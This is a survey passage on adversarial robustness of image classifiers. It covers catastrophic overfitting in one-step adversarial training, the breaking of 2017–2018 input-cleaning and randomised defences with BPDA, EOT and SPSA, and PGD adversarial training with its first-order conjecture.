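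In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded a collapse in robustness during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from the original image, with a budget of 8/255. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM, so FGSM approximated the stronger attack well. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had become more robust.

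The same collapse can happen in training with one-step attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it for a one-step version of DeepFool and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst case exactly if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient changes between nearby points. Their gradient alignment is

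E [ cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ]

where η is a random change within the budget, and cos(u, v) is the dot product of u and v divided by the product of their lengths. An alignment of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction. At 0 they are perpendicular on average, so the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about the gradient a short distance away. In the training run above, alignment fell sharply when the accuracy under PGD collapsed.

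It also helps explain why a random start works. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to more varied changes, since plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly the full budget, but that variety can't be essential. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on PGD examples pushed to the full budget in every pixel, the network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

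They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total change smaller. The random move and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping to the budget shrinks the change further. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average change is about as large as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The error from treating the loss as linear grows roughly with the square of the distance, so reducing the change from 8/255 to 7/255 cuts the error by nearly a quarter. Training with a 7/255 FGSM step and no random start gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% they got with random starts.

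If that is right, random starts postpone the problem, and a larger budget should bring it back. Random-start training worked up to a budget of 9/255 but gave 0% accuracy under PGD at 10/255. Longer training can also bring it back. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), random-start training collapsed after about 70 epochs, whereas Wong and colleagues had trained for 30 in their main comparison.

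Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, keeps the single step accurate by adding a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets too, but it requires extra computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) first replaces this term with one that compares logits and needs less computation, and then uses added noise alone. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) instead sets the smallest gradient entries to zero before taking the step. Otherwise, FGSM takes a full-sized step for each of these entries, even though a slight change in the image could reverse its sign.

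Preventing the collapse doesn't make one-step training as good as PGD training. In the experiments from the paper on learnable initialisation, GradAlign reached 48.17% accuracy under 10-step PGD, while PGD training reached 53.33%. The paper's own method, which learns where the one-step attack should start, reached 52.81% and took about a third as long as PGD training.

### Later work on the collapse

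The attack can also start to lower the loss on some images instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) calls the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which creates more of them. Lin found that a penalty that suppresses these examples can prevent the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern.

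Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, focus on the fixed size of the training step. They took a collapsed network trained with a budget of 8/255 and ran FGSM with different step sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. True robust accuracy can't increase with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. The network had learned to resist steps of particular sizes, as in the example with t(8 − t)/16, which they call epsilon overfitting.

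SORA therefore chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p the signs of its entries, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in direction p. The ratio

r = p·g′ / p·g

compares the slope after the step with the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic along this direction, the slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at α/(1 − r). In the earlier example, the slope is 0.5 at t = 0 and −0.5 at t = 8, so r = −1 and the formula gives 8/2 = 4, exactly where the loss peaks.

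A normal training step already computes g to make the adversarial example, and computing g′ takes little more than extending the backward pass to the input. To avoid a second attack on the same images, SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches. It also replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and limits the resulting step size to twice the budget. Each input value then gets its own random step between zero and that size. With a budget of 8/255, the limit applies whenever the average of r is above about 0.68. The training attack is second-order in the sense that it uses curvature, although it never computes a Hessian.

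The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, provides an early warning. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

They evaluated SORA on six datasets and four types of network, using 10-step PGD and AutoAttack, the combination of attacks by Croce and Hein that a later section describes. The differences were largest on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. SORA had 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM training, 1.89% for Lin's penalty, and 1.90% for N-FGSM, which uses stronger random noise. The differences were much smaller on ImageNet-100, where SORA had 18.56% accuracy and Lin's penalty had 17.18%.

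These comparisons use one fixed configuration per method, which favours a method designed to work without retuning. Teymourian and colleagues tried other settings for the competing methods but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout training, so its curvature estimate made little difference. The estimate mattered much more on PathMNIST, where accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the adaptive step size.

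Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined a network's weights as it lost robustness during training. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from an average of recent values, which was still robust, to their values after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, even though the network lost about 70% of its robustness. The loss therefore put almost no pressure on the network to return to the robust weights.

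Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Training with this remedy gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset. None of the four runs with it collapsed, but the reset triggered in only one of them. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%.

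For comparison, Pan lists published AutoAttack results for 19 fast training methods, not including SORA. Random-start FGSM training averages 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, and GradAlign averages 47.99%. Plain FGSM training still scores 37.28%. The benchmark tests the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images during training, so this score mostly reflects the network before it collapsed.

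### Choosing a different attack for the test

A network's accuracy under the attack used to train it is weak evidence of robustness, because training can make that attack ineffective without making the network robust. In one run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied, the same network had 86.7% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD with the same perturbation budget. Both attacks are first-order, but PGD was stronger because its small steps could follow the loss surface where it curved.

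Adding a few steps to the attack may not be enough to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues could detect it by running 5-step PGD on a single batch of training images, but Pan found that 3-step PGD missed it completely. With steps of 2/255, 3-step PGD can move a pixel at most 6/255 from where it starts. Accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was breaking the network.

High accuracy under 10-step PGD doesn't guarantee robustness either. One of Pan's runs kept a high accuracy under this attack on the held-out images even though its robustness on the test images had collapsed. In SORA's PathMNIST results, accuracy is about ten points higher under 10-step PGD than under AutoAttack, so the weaker attack clearly overestimated robustness even for a network that hadn't collapsed.

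## Input-cleaning and randomised defences of 2017 and 2018

Distillation and one-step training changed the network's own gradients. In 2017, several research groups left the classifier largely alone and added a step before it that cleaned the image or altered it at random. They expected this step to destroy adversarial changes, which are small and closely matched to one network. Their tests seemed to confirm this, but most attacked the classifier without the step. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues attacked the complete systems, and in most cases accuracy fell to 10% or less.

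### Four ways to process an image before classifying it

JPEG compression, one of the simplest input-cleaning steps, rounds off fine detail. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, alongside more elaborate transformations such as rebuilding a picture from small patches of clean images. They argued that the best of these were hard to attack because they have no derivative and involve random choices.

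*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a defence based on a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it and so gives every image a probability. Adversarial images had unusually low probabilities. PixelDefend therefore "purifies" each input by replacing each value in turn with the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original (16 brightness levels on CIFAR-10).

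The high-level guided denoiser also cleans the image, but it uses a neural network to do so in a single pass. The network is trained to make the classifier's logits for the cleaned image match those for the original.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, and nobody knows in advance which one the classifier will receive.

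The guided denoiser won a 2017 competition for defences, and random resizing, combined with the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues, came second of 107 entries. The second-placed system faced 156 different attacks, but the attackers had no access to the models and didn't know which defence they faced, so none of the attacks tested the system against someone with that access or knowledge.

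Most of the groups tested their own defences by making adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then running them through the defence. This is a transfer attack, even though the source and target share all their classifier weights, and it can fail simply because the processing step makes the two models different. The denoiser's designers acknowledged that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini (2018) reply in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that security against such an attacker is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak attacker.

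### How SPSA estimates a gradient

To attack a complete system whose gradient is missing or useless, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an optimisation method from 1992. It needs only the system's logits. The quantity it tries to reduce is the margin between the correct class y and its strongest rival, which becomes negative when the system makes a mistake:

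J(x) = z_y(x) − max_{j≠y} z_j(x)

Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Draw n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ, in which every entry is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each vector, evaluate the margin at x + δvᵢ and at x − δvᵢ, where δ is a small fixed distance.
3. Average the results into an estimated gradient, g = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ · [J(x + δvᵢ) − J(x − δvᵢ)] / 2δ.
4. Move to x − αg, and pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.

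Consider an image with two pixels and a defence that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Writing r₁ and r₂ for the rounded values, let the margin be

J = 3r₁ − 2r₂ − 0.3

The image is (0.5, 0.5), so the margin is 0.2 and the label is correct. Both pixels lie in the middle of a rounding step, where the true gradient is (0, 0), so PGD started from this point would not move.

With δ = 0.1 and the vector (1, 1), the attacker evaluates the margin at (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4) and gets 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by 2δ gives 1, and multiplying this by the vector gives the estimate (1, 1). For the vector (1, −1), the points are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the margins are 0.7 and −0.3. The quotient is 5, so the estimate is (5, −5). The average of the two estimates is (3, −2), which is exactly the slope that the rounding hid.

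With α = 0.05, the step leads to (0.35, 0.6). If the budget is 0.1, the projection raises the first pixel to 0.4. The margin at (0.4, 0.6) is 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.3, so the system gives the wrong label. This took five evaluations, four for the estimate and one to check the result.

The vector (1, 1) alone would have given the wrong sign for the second pixel. If the margin has slope w, a single pair of evaluations estimates the slope for pixel i as

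wᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} wⱼvⱼvᵢ

The sum is noise from all the other pixels. It averages to zero because the signs are random, but it is large when there are many pixels. For d inputs with slopes of similar size, averaging n pairs leaves an error of about √(d/n) times the slope. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 pairs per step, which makes the error about 0.6 times the slope on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, and nearly six times the slope on a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. The attack can still make progress on the larger image, because the errors of different pixels largely cancel in their effect on the margin while the useful parts of the estimates add up, but it needs more queries.

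Natural evolution strategies, another method that averages random trials, did almost as well as SPSA on an undefended ImageNet network. Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free optimiser was relatively unimportant.

### Which attack broke which defence

They first ran a test in the style of each original paper, then an attack of their own on the full system. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255.

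| Defence | Data and budget | Test in the original style | Accuracy | Attack on the full system | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | Transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | Transferred PGD | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | Transferred examples | 75% | PGD | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | Attack on 21 fixed patterns | 36% | Gradient steps with new random patterns | about 1% |

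Only PixelDefend and JPEG compression needed a gradient-free attack. JPEG compression was a weak defence, but Uesato and colleagues included it because it shows the mechanism clearly. Its rounding leaves gradient attacks without a usable slope, as in the two-pixel example. Transferred examples that reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0% left it at 15% when the images were compressed first. SPSA treated the compression and the classifier as one function and found an adversarial example for every image.

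The guided denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so standard PGD can attack the denoiser and classifier together as one longer network. Athalye and Carlini confirmed this on the released code. With a budget of 4 levels, unmodified PGD reduced accuracy to 0% and could make the system output any chosen label. The original 75% accuracy was measured with a transfer attack that left out the denoiser. That attack overstated accuracy by at least 75 points because of this omission, not because of gradient masking.

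Including the defence in the attack also defeated a detector that Song and colleagues had built from the same PixelCNN. The detector flags images to which the PixelCNN assigns a suspiciously low probability. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of natural images, it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. Uesato and colleagues then added the PixelCNN's probability to the attack's objective, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these images, and the PixelCNN rated them as more probable than the natural images they came from.

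### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye and colleagues took a different route. Instead of avoiding broken gradients, they worked out how each defence had broken them and repaired the damage. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains an operation without a derivative or is numerically unstable.
- *Stochastic gradients* depend on random choices that the defence makes at test time, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.
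- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations. The chain rule multiplies one factor per stage, and a hundred stages with a factor of 0.5 leave less than 10⁻³⁰ of the original signal.

A defence can combine several of these, and each has its own remedy.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

A gradient computation has a forward pass, which calculates the output, and a backward pass, which applies the chain rule in reverse. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the part that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation.

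The simplest case is a preprocessor g in front of a classifier f. A preprocessor has to leave the picture recognisable, so g(x) ≈ x, and its derivative should be roughly that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker can then use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

In the two-pixel example, BPDA rounds the image and then takes the gradient of 3r₁ − 2r₂ − 0.3 at the rounded point. With one forward and one backward pass, this gives (3, −2), the direction that SPSA needed four evaluations to find. The white-box attacker on the staircase in the first section used the same method.

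Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) show in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that passing gradients through JPEG compression takes little code. The forward function compresses and decompresses the image, and the backward function returns the gradient it receives unchanged, as if the layer were the identity. This is also known as the straight-through estimator. For other layers, the attacker looks for a smooth function that approximates the layer's output.

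Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. On a network with thermometer encoding alone, the designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget.

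The attack must use the replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack was many times less effective on thermometer encoding and failed completely on PixelDefend. If the replacement is the identity, using it in both passes removes the defence from the calculation, so the attacker is only making transfer examples on the undefended classifier.

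BPDA gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more iterations than PGD on a smooth network. It also depends on a good differentiable stand-in for the defence, and no general rule guarantees one. A stand-in was easy to find for pixel deflection, a defence that replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then denoises the picture. Athalye and Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with existing techniques.

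### Expectation over transformation

Against a randomised defence, an attacker wants an image that fools the classifier under most of the random transformations t that it might apply. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore attacks the average. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random samples:

∇ E_t[ f(t(x)) ] = E_t[ ∇f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

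Suppose a defence chooses between patterns A and B with equal probability, and the margin of a two-pixel image has slope (1, 3) under A and (−4, 2) under B. An attack on A alone lowers both pixels by ε, which cuts the margin by 4ε under A but raises it by 2ε under B. The average slope is (−1.5, 2.5), so EOT raises the first pixel and lowers the second by ε each, which cuts the margin by 2ε under A and by 6ε under B.

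Xie and colleagues had found that an attack concentrated on a few patterns works much less well on others. When they ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on an Inception-v3 network with 21 fixed patterns, accuracy fell to 0.6% on those patterns but was still 62.9% on fresh random ones. The gap appeared even when the patterns differed only slightly. In a test where the picture had only four possible positions in the frame and the attacker used three of them, DeepFool, another gradient attack, left 0.9% accuracy on those three and 97.2% on the fourth.

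They took these results as evidence that randomisation works, but DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and an image that has only just crossed is easily pushed back. FGSM, which always uses the whole budget, lost much less of its effect. With the 21 patterns and a budget of 10 levels, it reduced accuracy to 32.8%, the lowest for that network, even though FGSM is usually the weaker attack.

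An attacker can average gradients over a random sample of patterns instead of attacking all 12,528, which Xie and colleagues called "computationally impossible". The error of an average over k random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and depends on how much the gradients vary between patterns, not on the number of patterns. Uesato and colleagues got accuracy down to about 1% by drawing new random patterns during the attack, so that the noise evened out over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with a larger budget of 0.031 and reduced the 32.8% accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

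The same method worked against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network while it runs. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero that made some gradients explode.

Later defences used a much greater variety of transformations. The Barrage of Random Transforms, from 2019, applies several of 25 transformations in random order, and there are more than six million possible sequences of five. Mucsányi and colleagues still counted it among the best defences in 2023, citing tests in which EOT with 10 or 40 samples failed to reduce accuracy to zero. This is weak evidence, because long random sequences can make the gradients vary so much that 40 samples give a poor average. The attack then needs more samples, or better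 approximations of the transformations that have no derivatives.

### Reparameterisation

Some defences run an optimisation before they classify. Defense-GAN has a generator G, a network that turns a vector of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. It uses many steps of gradient descent to find the z whose picture G(z) is closest to the input, then classifies that picture. Gradients computed through these steps tend to vanish or explode.

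Reparameterisation avoids the inner loop by a change of variable, x = h(z). The attacker chooses a differentiable h whose outputs the defence should leave alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z

If the input is already a picture that the defence would produce, there is nothing to clean. The attacker can then search over z and differentiate only through the classifier and h. Against Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the attack minimises

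‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ′(G(z))

where ℓ′ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

The search took 50,000 steps per digit, less than a minute, and always found an adversarial example among the generator's own pictures. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such a picture unchanged and misclassify it. The real one doesn't find the closest z exactly, so it changes the picture slightly, which was enough to stop the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of digits. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend. Reparameterisation is sound in theory, but in their study it defeated only an idealised defence.

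### The nine ICLR defences

The defences came from ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues tested the defences from all nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a proof, each under the threat model its authors chose. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of each method alone, except for the two that consist of adversarial training. The ℓ₂ budgets are normalised Euclidean distances.

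| Defence | Obfuscated gradient | Data and budget | Main attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet, 0.005 (ℓ₂) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT | 0% |
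| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, 0.005 (ℓ₂) | BPDA | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 (ℓ∞) | Iterative gradient attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 (ℓ∞) | Iterative gradient attack | 15% |

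Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as fully circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented. The rows are hard to compare because the datasets and budgets differ.

The six include local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input lies among its neighbours, although its authors proposed it for studying adversarial examples and said they didn't intend it as a defence. They had also tried to evade it with a gradient attack and failed completely. Athalye and colleagues succeeded with an oblivious attack, a kind that most of the other defences could stop. They left the detector out of the attack and made examples that the classifier misread with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

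The two defences without obfuscated gradients both use adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the published claims, and a later section covers one of them, the PGD-trained network. Adversarial training also explains some of the higher scores for systems that combine it with another defence. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a published accuracy of 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%. That is lower than PGD training achieved without the encoding, probably because the combined network was trained on the designers' weaker attack. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network made it no more robust.

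### PixelDefend by two routes

The closest comparison between the two papers is on PixelDefend, which both attacked on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same budget. SPSA reduced its accuracy to 10% and BPDA reduced it to 9%.

Song and colleagues had tried attacking the whole system. They wrote the purification as one long differentiable network and ran an iterative gradient attack on it. After about ten hours of computing for 100 images, the attack returned every image unaltered. They identified vanishing gradients as the cause, but still listed the failure as evidence that adversarial examples against the combined system are hard to find. They also argued that gradient descent was bad at raising an image's probability under the PixelCNN, and that a change that fools the PixelCNN need not fool the classifier, because the two had been trained separately. They promised to release their code and invited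 attacks.

The further reasons were weaker than they looked. Uesato and colleagues found that gradient descent could raise the probability the PixelCNN assigns to an image once they represented pixel values on a continuous scale instead of as 256 separate options. An attacker also doesn't have to fool the PixelCNN separately, because the attack succeeds if the purified image still gets the wrong label.

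The agreement between 10% and 9% is less exact than it seems. SPSA took so much computation here that Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The two groups also used different versions of PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues purified images by gradient descent, while Athalye and colleagues kept the value-by-value procedure but used a newer PixelCNN. This may also be why the starting accuracies differ so much. Song and colleagues had reported 46% for an ordinary ResNet at this budget, while Uesato and colleagues' replication reached 75% under its strongest transferred attack.

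Still, one attack estimates slopes from outputs over a finite distance, while the other computes exact gradients of the classifier and ignores the derivative of the purifier. They are therefore less likely to share a weakness than two versions of PGD would be. Both figures are nevertheless upper bounds, and Uesato and colleagues suspected that a longer search would find more adversarial examples. PixelDefend's slowness limits what attackers can try, but Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust because it takes ten times as long to attack. Designers have since returned to purification with diffusion models, which a later section covers.

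### What a gradient-free attack adds, and what it costs

To use BPDA, EOT or reparameterisation, an attacker has to find the operation that breaks the gradient, understand why it does so and choose a suitable replacement. SPSA doesn't require this analysis. It attacked JPEG compression and PixelDefend in the same way, although one rounds numbers and the other runs a long optimisation. An evaluator can therefore use SPSA to get the warning described in the first section before understanding how the defence works.

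SPSA needs many queries. With 8,192 pairs per step and up to 100 steps, it can use about 1.6 million evaluations on one image, whereas a gradient attack of 100 steps uses 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, but even these could use well over 100,000 evaluations. These settings favour reliability over efficiency. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA brought accuracy below 5% with only 2,048 evaluations.

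Attacks that need many evaluations take much longer against a slow defence. The original PixelDefend purified 3.6 images per second on one graphics processor, so 1.6 million evaluations would take more than five days for a single image. Uesato and colleagues chose their faster purifier partly for this reason. Using a repaired gradient takes so much less computation that an evaluator can test whole datasets, try several budgets and aim for particular labels.

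This suggests running a gradient-free attack on a modest sample and looking for a broken gradient if it succeeds more often than the gradient-based attack. The first check, though, should be whether the gradient-based attack includes the whole defence. This takes almost no effort, and PGD broke the guided denoiser once the denoiser was included in the attack. Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of obfuscated gradients, which a later section discusses along with a counterexample, a noise-injecting defence.

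Sometimes the original paper already contains evidence that its attack was too weak. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy under its white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another adversarially trained network. By the inference in the first section, the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test inputs. The transfer result could not show how many more it had missed, and BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%.

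## Adversarially trained networks: where attacks of different order agree

Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in two of the nine ICLR defences, and both were forms of adversarial training. The better known is the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Stronger attacks have since lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by a few percentage points, whereas they lowered PixelDefend's from 75% to about 10%. Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks also give similar results on PGD-trained networks, so these networks are useful for testing how strongly such agreement supports a claim of robustness.

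### PGD training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues start from the adversarial risk L and look for the network weights θ that make it as small as possible:

min over θ of E [ max ℓ(m_θ(x′), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the worst permitted change to each input. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem. Training alternates between them, one batch of images at a time:

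1. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD from there. On CIFAR-10 this meant 7 steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8, and on MNIST 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights may change which alteration is worst. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient is still correct if the attack has found the true maximum. Suppose the loss is θδ, with a single weight θ = 2 and a change δ between −1 and 1. The worst change is δ = 1, and the worst loss is |θ| = 2. With δ fixed at 1, the slope of θδ with respect to θ is 1, which is also the slope of |θ| at θ = 2, so training correctly lowers θ. If a poor attack returned δ = −0.5, the slope would be −0.5, and training would raise θ and increase the worst loss.

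The theorem assumes an exact maximum and a smooth loss. PGD finds only approximate maxima, and the loss has kinks because the networks contain ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

The network also has to be large enough. A robust decision boundary must stay some distance from every image, which makes it more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Small networks trained on PGD examples predicted the same class for every input, even though they could be accurate with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider.

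### The first-order conjecture

PGD training is limited by how well PGD finds inputs that raise the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much worse inputs than PGD does, and therefore that a network robust to PGD is robust to all such attacks. They compare this with cryptography, where a system has to resist only attackers with realistic computing power.

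Their main evidence comes from restarting the attack. For five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points, and the directions from the image to them were nearly perpendicular to one another. An image therefore has many separate adversarial maxima of similar height, and a single run of PGD gives a fair estimate of that height.

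Restarts can't rule out a higher maximum that PGD rarely reaches, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. If one starting point in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Restarts that reach similar losses can also produce different labels, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the label of an image close to the decision boundary. This is why twenty random starts lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by 2.5 points.

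Later results broadly support the conjecture on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein's improved first-order attacks, described in the first section, lowered the score of a network from Mądry and colleagues by less than three points, so PGD was only slightly weaker than the best first-order attacks.

Transferred attacks did less damage than white-box attacks. Seven-step PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0% using the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% using those of an independently trained copy. Examples made on a copy that had never trained on adversarial examples reduced it only to 86.0%, so an evaluator who tried only that attack would have concluded that the network had almost no weaknesses.

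### Comparing PGD and SPSA image by image

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, the gradient-free attack that had broken PixelDefend and JPEG compression, to check a PGD-trained network for hidden gradient masking. They had no particular reason to suspect this network, but Tramèr and colleagues had shown that training on one-step attacks can mask gradients, and training on PGD might do so more subtly. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, the network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

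The tests used 1,000 images, so these percentages give the approximate number in each group. The successes include images that the network misclassified even without an attack.

| | PGD succeeds | PGD fails |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA succeeds | 488 | 2 |
| SPSA fails | 42 | 468 |

Combining the two attacks lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%. This is much stronger evidence than the overall accuracies alone, because SPSA could also have left 51% accuracy by succeeding on hundreds of images where PGD failed and failing on slightly more where PGD succeeded. The true robust accuracy would then have been far below 47%.

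This result supports the network's robustness because SPSA, using the same kind of search, had found adversarial examples for about 90% of images under PixelDefend, where gradient attacks had failed. If the PGD-trained network had hidden its weaknesses in a similar way, SPSA should have succeeded on many of the images that PGD missed. Uesato and colleagues also found that the two attacks reached similar margins for almost every image, including images that survived both attacks, where labels alone can't show how closely the attacks agree.

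However, 468 images survived two attacks that both move step by step in the direction that looks best nearby, although SPSA measures the slope over a short distance. On the staircase in the first section, FGSM and a narrow finite difference also agreed, and both gave estimates that were 20 points too high. Uesato and colleagues call their own comparison "far from conclusive".

The agreement doesn't hold on every PGD-trained network either, as the two-point gap between Square Attack and the best gradient attack on MNIST showed.

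### The Newton step

An attack that also uses curvature might find what both of these miss. It can start from the Taylor expansion in the first section, gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. Setting its derivative with respect to r to zero gives the Newton step:

r = −H⁻¹g

In one dimension, the Newton step is minus the slope divided by the curvature. In the earlier example of one-step training, the loss t(8 − t)/16 has slope 0.5 and curvature −0.125 at t = 0. The Newton step is therefore −0.5/(−0.125) = 4, where the loss peaks.

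This works because the loss in the example curves downwards. If the loss curves upwards, the same formula leads to its lowest point, and an attacker has to reverse the sign. Whether curvature helps therefore depends on the shape of the loss in real networks.

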